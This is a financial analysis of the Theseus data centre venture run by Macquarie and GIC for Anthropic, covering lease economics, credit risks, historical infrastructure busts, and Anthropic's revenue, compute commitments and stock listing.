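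Many airports, water companies and power grids can raise what they charge in line with a price index. Data centre rents usually rise by a fixed percentage instead, such as the 3% a year in the Louisiana lease linked to Anthropic. Global inflation averaged a little over 2% a year during the 20 years that GIC reports on, so a 3% annual increase would have outpaced it. But if inflation ran at 5% for 15 years, the rent would lose a quarter of its purchasing power.

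Fixed-rate debt would make up for much of this. In the previous section's example, a 3% annual increase lifts the owners' income after interest by 56% between the first year and the tenth, if they repay none of the loan in that time. That is slightly more than prices would rise over the same period at 5% inflation.

A "triple net" lease would also help, because Anthropic would have to pay the rising cost of maintenance and insurance. The building might hold its value too, since an existing site becomes more valuable as construction costs rise, provided that somebody still wants to rent it.

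Inflation could also turn out lower than GIC expects. GIC thinks heavy spending on AI will push prices up for a while, but that AI could later make companies so productive that prices start to fall. In that case, a fixed 3% increase would be worth more to a landlord than rent tied to an index. It would also cost Anthropic more, at a time when cheaper AI might be making it harder to charge high prices.

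All of this assumes that Theseus signs leases like the ones in Louisiana. It may instead agree to rents tied to a price index, and GIC would have good reason to ask for them.

### What GIC's 2026 framework changes

GIC began moving to a new investment framework on 1 April 2026, four months before the Theseus announcement. Its previous framework, from 2013, had a policy portfolio of core asset classes and separate active strategies meant to earn more. The new one starts from a government-approved Strategic Portfolio with three broad groups of assets.

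| Group | What GIC wants from it | Share of GIC's portfolio, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Equities | Growth | 56% |
| Fixed income | Income | 22% |
| Real assets | Protection against inflation | 22% |

The main practical change is that GIC can move money within each group more easily. For example, it no longer has to keep listed shares and private companies within separate limits. Within real assets, it can choose among infrastructure, property, commodities and other physical assets based on what each offers at the time. GIC also aims to beat the Strategic Portfolio over the long term, which gives its teams a reason to look for unusual deals instead of buying whatever the market holds.

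The framework makes a deal like Theseus easier to fit into GIC's portfolio, but it probably did not cause the deal. GIC has invested in infrastructure and property for decades, and its property team already listed data centres among the buildings it buys. Real assets fell slightly over the year, from 23% to 22% of GIC's portfolio, while equities rose from 51% to 56%.

GIC has not said which team will manage its part of Theseus. The infrastructure team is the obvious candidate, since the release mentions GIC's infrastructure experience. But in rich countries that team mostly buys mature assets with low or moderate risk, and an unbuilt site in the United States is not mature. Another possibility is the Integrated Strategies Group, which handles large deals that don't fit naturally with other teams.

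Theseus is also hard to place in one of the three groups. GIC now sorts its assets by what drives their returns, and a data centre looks like protection against inflation because it is a physical asset with a lease, but Anthropic has to pay the rent from what it earns or raises from investors. If Anthropic grew more slowly than expected, the rent would become less certain and Anthropic's shares would fall for much the same reason. Google's guarantee on the Louisiana rent weakens that link. Without a similar guarantee, Theseus would behave more like a growth investment than an inflation-protection label would suggest.

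### Where a leased data centre fits in GIC's view of AI

In *Beyond the Hype*, a long article in the annual report, GIC explains how it chooses AI investments. It thinks investors no longer need to ask whether AI can create economic value, and cites Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as one example. In early 2026, GIC surveyed nearly 200 North American businesses and found that more than half placed AI among their top three priorities. Performance, accuracy and data security influenced their choice of model more than cost did, which is encouraging for Anthropic because its models are expensive.

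GIC is much less sure who will make money from AI. It warns that the company with the latest breakthrough may not lead for long, that industries will adopt AI at very different speeds, and that the infrastructure requires enormous capital. To narrow the choice, GIC uses one framework to decide where to look and another to assess individual companies.

The first framework divides the market into enablers, which build the foundations of AI, such as computing hardware, networks and energy systems; monetisers, which sell products and services based on AI; and adopters, which use AI to improve an existing business. A leased data centre is an enabler. GIC's chief executive, Lim Chow Kiat, wrote in the report's opening letter that GIC was investing in "power, grid, and cooling capacity to support data centre growth", which is roughly what a data centre provides apart from its chips.

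This looks like the safest place to invest if nobody knows which AI products will win, because a company that makes electrical equipment can sell to all of the competitors. Theseus gives up part of that advantage, because it will design each site around the needs of one AI company. GIC's article also seems to count developers of large language models as enablers, since it lists them there as an example of private companies taking the lead. The framework would therefore put Anthropic and its landlord in the same category, even though a shareholder and a landlord make money from Anthropic in different ways.

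Under its second framework, GIC looks for a moat, good management and momentum. The framework was clearly written for operating companies, and only part of it applies to a building.

| Quality | What GIC looks for | How it applies to a Theseus site |
|---|---|---|
| Moat | An advantage that rivals find hard to copy | Land with power and permits, which can take years to get |
| Management | Leaders with a sound AI strategy who can carry it out | Theseus has not named its managers |
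| Momentum | Early success that produces better data and a better product | The lease fixes the rent, however well Claude sells |

A Theseus site does best on the first test. Its advantage would last as long as electricity remained scarce, which could be many years, but new power plants and grid connections would eventually weaken it. On the other two tests, management and momentum, GIC would mostly be judging Anthropic. Both determine whether Anthropic can keep paying the rent, but the landlord receives no extra income if the company does very well.

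GIC believes that AI will keep advancing in the long run but that "periodic slowdowns in AI-related investment spending are possible". A long lease is a reasonable defence against a short slowdown, because Anthropic would still owe the same rent. But this protects only sites with signed leases. Theseus intends to develop a series of projects, and a slowdown could leave it with land and equipment for sites that Anthropic no longer needed.

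Elsewhere in the report, GIC says it is uncertain whether the boom in AI shares can last, and lists "AI circular financing" among the risks. The term usually means that investors or suppliers fund an AI company, which then spends the money with them. GIC's position comes close to this, because it has helped fund a company that will pay it rent.

### GIC's shares in Anthropic

GIC first announced a large investment in Anthropic in the company's $13 billion Series F funding round in 2025. In February 2026 it led the $30 billion Series G together with the investment firm Coatue, which valued Anthropic at $380 billion, according to GIC (2026). It invested again in May, when Anthropic (2026) raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. This time four other firms led the round, and GIC was one of six co-leads below them.

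| Round | Date | Amount raised | Anthropic's value afterwards | GIC's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series F | 2025 | $13 billion | Not given by GIC | Significant investor |
| Series G | February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | Lead investor, with Coatue |
| Series H | May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | One of six co-leads |

GIC has not disclosed how much it put into any of these rounds. Its gain so far must be large in percentage terms. Before the new money arrived in May, investors valued Anthropic at $900 billion, about 2.4 times its value in February, so GIC's Series G shares had roughly that gain on paper after three and a half months. (This ignores any other shares that Anthropic issued in between.)

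GIC has explained its purchase of Anthropic shares in more detail than its investment in Theseus. Chris Emanuel, who heads its Technology Investment Group, cited Anthropic's leadership team and technical depth. Choo Yong Cheen, the chief investment officer for private equity, called Anthropic "the clear category leader in enterprise AI". Both men choose companies they expect to grow quickly. Someone deciding whether to build a data centre would ask different questions, such as whether the rent covers the interest and who else could use the site.

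GIC's experience as a shareholder may still have helped bring about the deal. By August it had studied Anthropic over at least three funding rounds and was using Claude in its own research system. One of its groups exists to share what technology investors learn across different types of asset. An investor new to Anthropic would have needed longer to accept a tenant without a strong credit rating. It is equally possible that Anthropic or Macquarie approached GIC because it has a great deal of money and rarely needs it back soon.

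Theseus also gives GIC steadier income alongside its risky investment in Anthropic's shares. If Anthropic survived but turned out to be worth half of what investors paid in May, the shares GIC bought in that round would lose half their value, while the data centres would still earn the full rent. If Anthropic's value doubled, the shares would double in value and the rent would stay the same. GIC could still lose on both investments if Anthropic failed.

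Macquarie Asset Management has no comparable public record as an Anthropic shareholder. Anthropic did not name it among the main investors in the May round, though the list was not complete. The list did include Blackstone and MGX, which bought Macquarie's earlier data centre companies.

### When the two owners might disagree

For the first few years, Macquarie and GIC want much the same thing. Both gain if Theseus finds sites with power, keeps construction costs down and persuades Anthropic to sign long leases at a good rent. They may start to disagree once a building is finished and Anthropic has moved in.

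If Macquarie invests through a closed-end fund, a deadline and a large performance fee will encourage it to sell. GIC has neither, and a finished building with steadily rising rent is close to what its infrastructure team normally looks for. GIC could buy out Macquarie's clients, or keep its own share while they sell theirs to someone else. The announcement does not say whether one owner can force the other to sell.

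Macquarie's previous partners have usually sold when it did. PSP Investments sold its stake in AirTrunk in the same deal as Macquarie, and the co-investors in Aligned sold alongside Macquarie's funds. GIC may also be less patient than its mandate suggests. In his letter, Lim described moving money out of "maturing positions" as a core skill, and a fully leased data centre might count as one. If buyers were offering capitalisation rates of 6%, GIC might prefer to sell at a profit and build again.

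Fees are another possible source of disagreement. Macquarie's performance fees on Aligned came partly from co-investors, so clients who invest directly in a project can still owe Macquarie a share of the gain. GIC may have agreed to something similar for Theseus, and Macquarie would then also profit from selling GIC's share. Alternatively, GIC may have used its position as joint owner of the platform to negotiate paying no fee. It would then keep more of the rent and have less reason to follow Macquarie's timetable.

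## The sceptical case: a property investment that depends on one company

Sceptics worry that Macquarie and GIC will both depend on Anthropic to pay the rent, though the two may disagree about when to sell a building. Most of the relevant warnings came from central banks, regulators and rating agencies in 2026. These warnings were about AI data centres in general, and some were written before Theseus existed.

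The argument has four steps:

1. A Theseus site gets most of its income from one tenant.
2. That tenant's income depends on demand for AI.
3. The companies most likely to replace the tenant depend on the same demand.
4. A fall in demand could therefore stop the rent just when a new tenant is hardest to find.

### One tenant for every building

Theseus plans a series of sites, so its owners could survive a late power connection at one of them. But if Anthropic stopped paying, every site would lose its main tenant at once.

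Lenders have become more selective about data centres amid doubts that these properties are a distinct asset class, according to *With Data Centers, Lenders Are Getting a Lot More Selective* (Coen, 2026). If they are not, a lender has to judge each loan by its tenant and its building.

Infrastructure investors reply that the lease matters more than the number of tenants. *Asset Managers Emphasize Long Leases as AI Data-Center Credit Risks Draw Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Ares, Blue Owl and Blackstone, three large US investment managers, have all emphasised their long contracts. They have a point, since many wind farms sell all their electricity to one utility for 15 or 20 years, and lenders accept this if the utility is financially sound.

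A long lease protects the owner only if the tenant cannot leave early. In June, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned in its *Annual Economic Report 2026* that many data centre leases contain "embedded exit clauses" and that the parties disclose little about their terms. It was referring to buildings leased to hyperscalers, the largest cloud computing companies. Nobody has published the exit terms for Theseus. In the 100 MW example used earlier, owners who repaid their $840 million loan in equal instalments over 15 years would still owe about $640 million after five. If the tenant left then, its rent would have repaid only about a quarter of the loan.

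### Whether demand for AI is as strong as it looks

Google could pay for an unused data centre out of its advertising income, but Anthropic sells little except AI. The rating agency KBRA rated Anthropic BB+, one step below investment grade, according to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating* (2026).

Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank, wrote in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that circular financing was "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". A chipmaker that funds one of its customers can report sales before any outside customer has paid for AI. This makes chip sales a less reliable measure of demand than Anthropic's revenue, which comes from customers who pay to use Claude.

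Rating agencies have a similar difficulty with the cloud companies. In *Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with hyperscalers?*, Nangle (2026) quotes S&P's analysts as writing that "the big six hyperscalers don't quantify their returns on investment on AI". S&P therefore assumes that the spending, more than $7 trillion in the five years to 2030, will pay off. A landlord forecasting Anthropic's income for 2040 has even less information, because Anthropic lacks the cloud companies' long public records.

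The shortage of data centre space in 2026 is better evidence of what companies need now than of what they will need in ten years. Anthropic has been short of computing power, and almost no data centre space is vacant. But the BIS pointed out that shortages can lead to overbuilding, because companies sign long contracts to secure capacity before their rivals do. Anthropic's policy of reserving buildings early fits this description.

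A fall in Anthropic's share price would not necessarily interrupt the rent, but the landlord could still suffer if it needed a new loan during a market slump. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026) models a slump in which US shares fall by 45% over six quarters and the extra interest that companies pay over safe rates rises by 3.5 percentage points. If the owners in the 100 MW example had to refinance at 10% instead of 6.5%, their annual return would fall from 18% to 10%, even if Anthropic never missed a payment.

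### Why a replacement tenant might not come

Ordinary landlords can survive a tenant's failure because their other tenants are usually doing well. AI landlords may not have that protection. *All chips in!*, by Bank of England staff, argues that cloud companies, AI developers, chipmakers and data centre operators all draw their expected earnings from the same source. In July the Bank of England warned that a shock could cause a "large and correlated negative earnings re-evaluation" across AI businesses.

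Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that Anthropic stops paying during the lease. If the owners could then find a new tenant four times out of five, the chance of ending up with an empty building would be 2%. But if a general AI slump had caused the default, they might find a new tenant only one time in five, and the chance would be 8%. An investor who judged the tenant and the rental market separately would estimate 2%, underestimating the risk by three-quarters.

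The weakness in this argument is that Anthropic could fail for reasons of its own. If customers left Claude for a rival's model, that rival would need more computing power and might want to take over a building with a working power connection. If half of the possible defaults were of this kind and half came from a general slump, the chance of an empty building in the example would be 5%. Theseus's owners are therefore better protected if Anthropic loses to a rival than if the whole industry does badly.

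The largest cloud companies also have other income, so they could rent a building in a slump that would ruin a smaller AI company. It is less certain that they would want it, because they would probably have spare data centres of their own, and the Bank of England warned that AI buildings "can quickly become outdated" if they cannot support the latest chips.

### What the lease is worth in a slump

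A fixed rent is most valuable to a landlord when market rents have fallen, which is also when the tenant most wants to escape it. If the market rent in the 100 MW example fell from $110 to $70 per kilowatt a month, the tenant would be overpaying by $48 million a year. A healthy company would have to keep paying, but a struggling one would ask for a lower rent, and the owners might agree because an empty building would earn nothing. At $70 the rent would still cover the interest on their loan, but their annual income after interest would drop from $65.4 million to $17.4 million.

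US bankruptcy law also limits what a lease is worth. A company that reorganises in bankruptcy can keep a lease and go on paying, or reject it. If it rejects the lease, the landlord can claim unpaid rent, but the law caps its claim for future rent at between one and three years' worth, even if the lease had 15 years to run.

A guarantee from a stronger company is the best answer to this problem. Google, for example, has promised to back Anthropic's leases in Kentucky, which can also give Google rights to the capacity, according to *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* (Brinsa, 2026). Nobody has announced a guarantor for Theseus.

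Guarantors are exposed to AI too, although companies like Google have other income. In November, the Bank of England estimated that the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceeded $4 trillion. It said these could come under strain "if expectations around future AI revenues were revised down", according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Insurance Journal's *AI Hyperscalers' Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026) reported that BIS economists listed "the activation of guarantees" among the ways trouble could spread to lenders.

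Infrastructure investors can also reply that they are able to wait. Slok (2026), in a paper for the European Central Bank's annual forum, argued that "patient capital" from pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds suits buildings that last for decades. A pension fund with a 20-year horizon has no depositors who can withdraw their money overnight, which is a good reason to expect fewer forced sales by owners such as GIC. Patience helps much less if the project has borrowed most of its cost, because a lender can seize the building if a loan is not repaid when it falls due. Moody's, another rating agency, has drawn attention to data centre loans that fall due between 2027 and 2029, according to EconoTimes.

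Lenders may be less steady than owners. Many loans that banks used to make now come from investment funds, which is known as private credit. The Financial Stability Board (2026), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, called private credit "untested in a prolonged economic downturn". Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund worried that "there's leverage by the borrowers and there's leverage by the investors", according to ChannelNews' *AI boom sparks warning from top economists as financial risks mount*. If a project's investors have also borrowed, a smaller fall in the building's value is enough to wipe them out.

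Official bodies are calmer about the financial system. BIS economists wrote in *Financing the AI boom* (2026) that the risks to it "appear moderate". When the European Central Bank simulated a severe shock to private credit, it found "limited" direct losses for eurozone financial firms, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. But regulators mainly want to know whether banks and markets would survive, and both easily could even if the owners of a few data centres lost all their equity.

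### GIC's double exposure

GIC owns shares in Anthropic and will own part of its data centres. Suppose, using invented figures, that it has put $100 million into each and that only two outcomes are possible.

| | Anthropic does well | Anthropic fails in an AI slump |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the shares | $150 million | $5 million |
| Value of the data centre equity | $120 million | $40 million |
| Total | $270 million | $45 million |

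If the bad outcome has a 20% chance, GIC's investments are worth $225 million on average. The average would be the same if the building had identical prospects but an unrelated tenant, though GIC's chance of losing on both investments would fall from 20% to 4%. GIC should therefore want a higher return from an Anthropic building than an investor with no Anthropic shares would.

If Anthropic went bankrupt, the building would do better as an investment than the shares, because a landlord with unpaid rent is a creditor and shareholders would receive nothing until creditors had been paid in full. The owners of Theseus would also keep the land, the power connection and the building.

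But they would rank behind the project's own lenders. If lenders had supplied 70% of the building's cost, the $40 million in the table would correspond to an 18% fall in the building's value. If the building had lost 30%, GIC's equity would be worth nothing, and GIC would have been better off with the shares.

How much such a loss matters depends on its size relative to the fund. Losing $155 million would take 15.5% of a $1 billion fund but only 0.03% of a $500 billion fund. If the larger fund had put $10 billion into the shares and another $10 billion into the buildings, it would lose about 3%, a little more than half of what GIC earns in an average year. GIC publishes none of these amounts, so its actual potential loss is unknown.

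GIC's total exposure to AI is larger than these two investments. It has also invested in Vantage, a data centre company with many sites, according to GIC's *Vantage Data Centers secures $1.6B investment in APAC platform*. However, Tan (2026) reported in *GIC posts lower 3.4% 20-year annualised real rate of return* that GIC expects AI to disrupt other industries. If AI succeeds, GIC's Anthropic shares could offset losses on companies that AI puts out of business.

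Macquarie's clients may have a similar problem even if they own no Anthropic shares. AI companies make up around half of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, according to the Bank of England. A pension fund that tracks the index and invests in Theseus through Macquarie would be exposed to AI through both investments. Theseus could also be a much larger part of one Macquarie fund than of GIC's whole portfolio.

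### Fibre networks and power plants around 2000

In its June report, the BIS compared the AI boom with the canal, railway and dotcom booms, in which real breakthroughs attracted "capital in excess of what commercial returns could ultimately justify". Two building booms around 2000 resemble Theseus more closely, because investors financed expensive physical assets that later proved useful.

Telecom companies laid fibre-optic cable assuming that internet traffic would keep growing extremely fast. By one widely quoted estimate, only 2.7% of the installed fibre was in use in 2002. Global Crossing, which had built a network linking 27 countries, filed for bankruptcy that January with debts of $12.4 billion, and its shareholders received nothing. In 2003 a company owned by Singapore's Temasek bought 61.5% of the reorganised business for $250 million.

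Builders had laid far more fibre than customers had ordered, since extra strands cost little once a trench was open. New equipment then let each strand carry much more data, and prices collapsed. Unlike the surplus fibre, a Theseus building would have a tenant before it went up. Better chips and cheaper models could still have an effect similar to that of the new optical equipment if they reduced the power needed per AI task faster than AI use grew.

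The fibre companies did have some long contracts. They sold each other rights to use capacity, often for 20 years or more, and some swapped capacity and recorded the swaps as revenue. Many of the buyers failed in the same slump as the sellers, which fits the sceptics' argument about shared risk very well.

The power plant boom is the better precedent for infrastructure investors. US companies added roughly 200 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity between 2000 and 2004. Many of the new plants were "merchant" plants, which sold electricity at the market price instead of under long contracts. So many plants opened at once that the gap between the price of electricity and the cost of gas narrowed until some could not cover their debts. Mirant filed for bankruptcy in 2003 with debts of $11.4 billion, and Calpine followed in 2005 with $22.5 billion.

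A 20-year lease would have protected those owners from the fall in prices, provided that the customer stayed solvent. Some plants had such contracts with energy traders, but the traders were in trouble themselves. In 2003 one trader, Aquila, paid about $105 million to end a 20-year agreement with a Louisiana plant that had opened the year before. The plant's owners got that money but lost 19 years of fixed payments when the market was at its weakest.

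Many of the plants became valuable again. In January 2025, the electricity company Constellation agreed to buy Calpine for more than $26 billion including debt, partly because data centres need so much power. Calpine's original shareholders had lost almost everything long before. A data centre with a good power connection might recover too, but its first owners would benefit only if they could keep it through a slump.

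### Where the two sides part

Infrastructure investors can accept most of the sceptics' argument and still want to own Theseus, because they disagree on three points:

- **The tenant's ability to pay.** Investors expect Anthropic, or a guarantor, to keep paying through a bad period. Sceptics expect it to need relief before the lease ends.
- **Residual value.** Investors think that scarce land and power would attract another tenant. Sceptics think that the building would suit few tenants, and that those few would be cutting back too.
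- **Who bears the building and financing risk.** Investors expect contractors, lenders and Anthropic to take part of it. Sceptics expect most of it to fall on the equity that Macquarie's clients and GIC supply.

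## Can Anthropic pay the rent for as long as the leases run?

Anthropic could easily afford a few Theseus buildings today. At JLL's average rent of $141 per kilowatt a month, a gigawatt of capacity would cost about $1.7 billion a year, or 2.5% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. But Theseus had no site by early December 2026, so its first building is unlikely to open before 2028, and a 15-year lease would then run into the 2040s. Over the same period, Anthropic has to pay about $900 billion under other contracts, nearly all for computing. The landlord's risk therefore depends on whether Anthropic can pay for everything it has ordered, because a tenant that runs out of money may stop paying even its small bills.

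### Revenue, costs and cash

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and slightly more in the third quarter alone. The third-quarter figures come from the amended Form S-1 of 2 November, which *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) compares with the original filing.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating profit or loss |
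|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | | −$1.7 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | 144% | +$1.0 billion |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | 47% | −$0.6 billion |

(The first row is the half-year total minus the second quarter.) Growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentage terms. Revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and by $5.4 billion in the third.

Computing is by far Anthropic's largest cost, at $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, or 55% of revenue. A year earlier, the company spent about twice its revenue on computing, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic told investors that the ratio improved because revenue grew faster than the cost of capacity it had ordered in advance. If revenue fell, the ratio would worsen, because Anthropic would still owe most of that cost.

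Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion spent on computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that its operating margin fell from 19% to 15% by Anthropic's own adjusted measure, which excludes those charges and staff pay in shares.

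The net losses look far worse, at $80.7 billion in the first half and $23.3 billion in the third quarter. Most of the third-quarter loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's value rises, the notes become worth more, and the company must record the increase as a cost. No cash leaves the business, so a landlord can largely ignore these charges. The first-half loss probably has the same cause, because the operating loss in those six months was only $693 million.

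Cash matters more, and at the end of September Anthropic had $146.6 billion available in cash, short-term investments and an unused credit line.

### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

Press figures for Anthropic's commitments range from $542 billion to more than $900 billion. The reports count different things. Some of the measures in the filing also overlap, so adding them together counts some contracts twice.

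| Measure | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Leases signed but not started, 30 June | $321.4 billion | Buildings and equipment that Anthropic could not yet use |
| Purchase commitments, 30 June | $265.6 billion | Fixed or minimum payments over 1 to 20 years |
| Agreements made or changed after 30 June | About $245 billion | Further minimum payments |
| Total in the amendment of 10 November | $900.9 billion | Purchases and leases together, including contracts signed after September |
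| Estimated further computing payments | $150 billion to $175 billion | Spending that Anthropic expects but leaves out of the total |

The first three figures come from Global Data Center Hub's summary of the October filing. Both June figures had grown about fivefold or more in six months. The leases cover chips as well as buildings. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom alone reach $161.2 billion. The last row is from *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026).

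Forlini added an earlier version of that estimate to a partial total of signed contracts to get $542 billion to $567 billion. Kahn (2026) combined cloud contracts with chip leases to get $750 billion in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The November total of $900.9 billion replaces both, because Anthropic calculated it and it includes contracts signed since the summer.

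Anthropic's compute payments run to 2045. The company owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, including that $70.7 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). A bond fund manager wrongly told the Wall Street Journal that the company had committed to spending $900 billion in two years, when the payments are spread over a much longer period.

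Anthropic may never have to pay about $186.2 billion of the money. Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026) reports from the final prospectus that the contracts for that sum depend on conditions or can still be terminated. Much of the rest is firm. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses their capacity, although it pays only as they deliver it, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026).

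The prospectus is a poor guide to whether Anthropic has signed anything with Theseus. Cape Fear Advisors (*Adding it Up*, 2026) compared it with the filings of Anthropic's partners and found that it does not name Akamai, a cloud company to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion. A first Theseus lease would probably be smaller, so the prospectus might not name Theseus either.

### When a lease appears on the balance sheet

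Under US accounting rules, a tenant puts a lease on its balance sheet when the landlord makes the building available, which may be years after the two sides sign. The tenant records a liability for the rent it owes and an asset for its right to use the building. Before that date it describes any large lease in the notes to its accounts, which is where the $321.4 billion appears. (A tenant that controls a building during construction has to record it earlier, and leases of a year or less can stay off the balance sheet.)

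The liability is smaller than the total rent because the rules require tenants to discount future payments to today's value. In the earlier 100 MW example, 15 years of flat rent at $132 million a year comes to $1.98 billion. A tenant discounting at 8% a year would record a liability of about $1.13 billion on the day it moved in. Comparing the lease totals in the notes with the debts on the balance sheet therefore overstates the leases.

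Purchase commitments are accounted for differently from leases. If Anthropic buys computing as a service, without controlling particular machines, it normally records the cost as it receives the service. A ten-year, $100 billion contract with a cloud company may therefore never appear on its balance sheet as a liability of that size, even if Anthropic cannot cancel it.

Separate companies set up to buy the chips borrow the $71 billion that the news site Forkast calls "off-balance-sheet chip-lease debt", so the loans belong on those companies' balance sheets. Anthropic owes them rent, which becomes a liability on its own balance sheet once the chips arrive. Writers often call both the loans and the rent "off balance sheet", which confuses those companies' debts with Anthropic's. The label suits a lease that has not started, but it does not mean that Anthropic has hidden the cost or can avoid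 paying it.

### Customers can leave sooner than Anthropic can

About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or $13.1 billion, came from business customers who pay for what they use, Kahn reported. Many of their contracts let them use less or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than its revenue in the second quarter.

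Anthropic's contracted revenue equals only about 15% of what it has to pay in the year from October 2026, and just over 1% of its total commitments. The company told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet those commitments. It has started offering lower rates to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending, and wider use of such contracts would make its revenue more dependable.

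Customers are free to spend less, but so far they have spent more. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much at the end of September as a year earlier, and about 250 of them had each spent more than $10 million over 12 months. A company that has built Claude into its software also needs time to replace it. Landlords are willing to give supermarkets 20-year leases, even though shoppers sign no long contracts, because people keep buying food. Anthropic has much less history to show that its customers will keep buying.

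Falling prices are a more immediate worry than cancellations. According to Nolan, cheaper new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. This was only 3.5% of third-quarter revenue, and growth in use easily made up for it. But if rivals forced prices down faster, customers could use Claude more and still pay Anthropic less.

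### How much revenue the commitments need

A rough calculation shows how much Anthropic has to grow. It assumes that payments are spread evenly within each period and that Anthropic can spend 55% of its revenue on computing, as it did in the first half of 2026, when it came close to breaking even. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year.

| Period | Average commitments per year | Revenue needed per year | Compared with third-quarter pace |
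|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $71 billion | $129 billion | 1.9 times |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $117 billion | $213 billion | 3.1 times |
| 2031 to 2045 | $30 billion | $54 billion | 0.8 times |

Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by just under 50% a year to average $213 billion a year in the second period. It grew by almost that much in the third quarter alone. The target is well within reach if demand stays strong, but few companies this large have grown so quickly for several years, and Anthropic expects its growth to slow.

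The requirement could be only about $109 billion a year, 1.6 times Anthropic's current pace, if all $186.2 billion of conditional contracts belonged to the second period and Anthropic dropped them all. It could also be higher, because Anthropic will probably buy computing it has not yet ordered.

The low figure for 2031 onwards is misleading because it leaves out replacement chips that Anthropic has not yet contracted for. Some of Anthropic's power and data centre contracts run 15 years longer than its chip leases, so in the 2030s it will still be paying for buildings whose first chips are out of date. It will need new chips to keep earning money from those buildings. Most of a Theseus lease would fall in these years.

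### How long the listing money would last

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It received about $91.6 billion from the public offering, before fees, and another $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to seven companies, including Google, Broadcom, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Anthropic (2026). Macquarie's investment bank had a junior role in selling the shares. The $117.6 billion would cover everything due by September 2027, even if no customer paid anything before then.

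The money available in September and the proceeds of the listing total about $264 billion. The next table estimates how long that would last if growth stopped. It includes the commitments and assumes other costs of $20 billion a year, slightly above the pace in the first half of 2026.

| Annual revenue from October 2026 | Shortfall in first year | Shortfall per year after that | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
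| Stays at $68 billion | $23 billion | $69 billion | About $16 billion left at the end of 2030 |
| Falls by a quarter | $40 billion | $86 billion | Money runs out in spring 2030 |
| Falls by half | $57 billion | $103 billion | Money runs out in autumn 2029 |

Anthropic could stop growing tomorrow and still pay its existing bills until the end of the decade, which is longer than the size of its commitments might suggest. In practice it would also cancel the contracts it could. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes one candidate, an agreement with SpaceX worth $1.25 billion a month that either side could end on 90 days' notice. But the total includes a credit line that Anthropic would have to repay and might not be able to use in a crisis.

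If Theseus's first building opened in late 2028 and Anthropic's revenue had halved, the owners might collect only about a year's rent before Anthropic ran out of money. They would still owe nearly all of their loan.

Anthropic could save more by cutting research. Serving customers cost it $2.4 billion of the $8.9 billion it spent on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn. Most of the rest probably went on training and developing new models. If Anthropic were in trouble, it could stop that work and keep selling its existing models, at least until rivals overtook them. This should reassure its lenders, but it is less comforting for a landlord, because without training Anthropic would need far fewer data centres and its newest leases would be obvious ones to escape.

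Anthropic is buying expensive short-term capacity, which suggests that demand still exceeds supply and gives good reason to expect growth to continue. Long leases on purpose-built sites should replace some of that capacity at lower cost. Anthropic would then have good reason to keep paying Theseus's rent while ending more expensive contracts elsewhere.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company bases its orders on a low-growth forecast, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, which it should beat about nine times out of ten. The rule is sensible, but its value depends on the forecast, and Anthropic has multiplied its commitments since then. A one-in-ten chance of doing worse is also uncomfortably high for a lender relying on 15 years of rent.

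Anthropic could also sell more shares. At the offering price of $83, it was worth about $1.5 trillion, so issuing new shares worth 5% of that would raise $75 billion, roughly a year's commitments at the current rate. The shares closed at just over $97 on their first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*) and fell 8.5% the next. But Anthropic would most need new money after disappointing results, when its shares would be worth much less.

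### What credit rating Anthropic has

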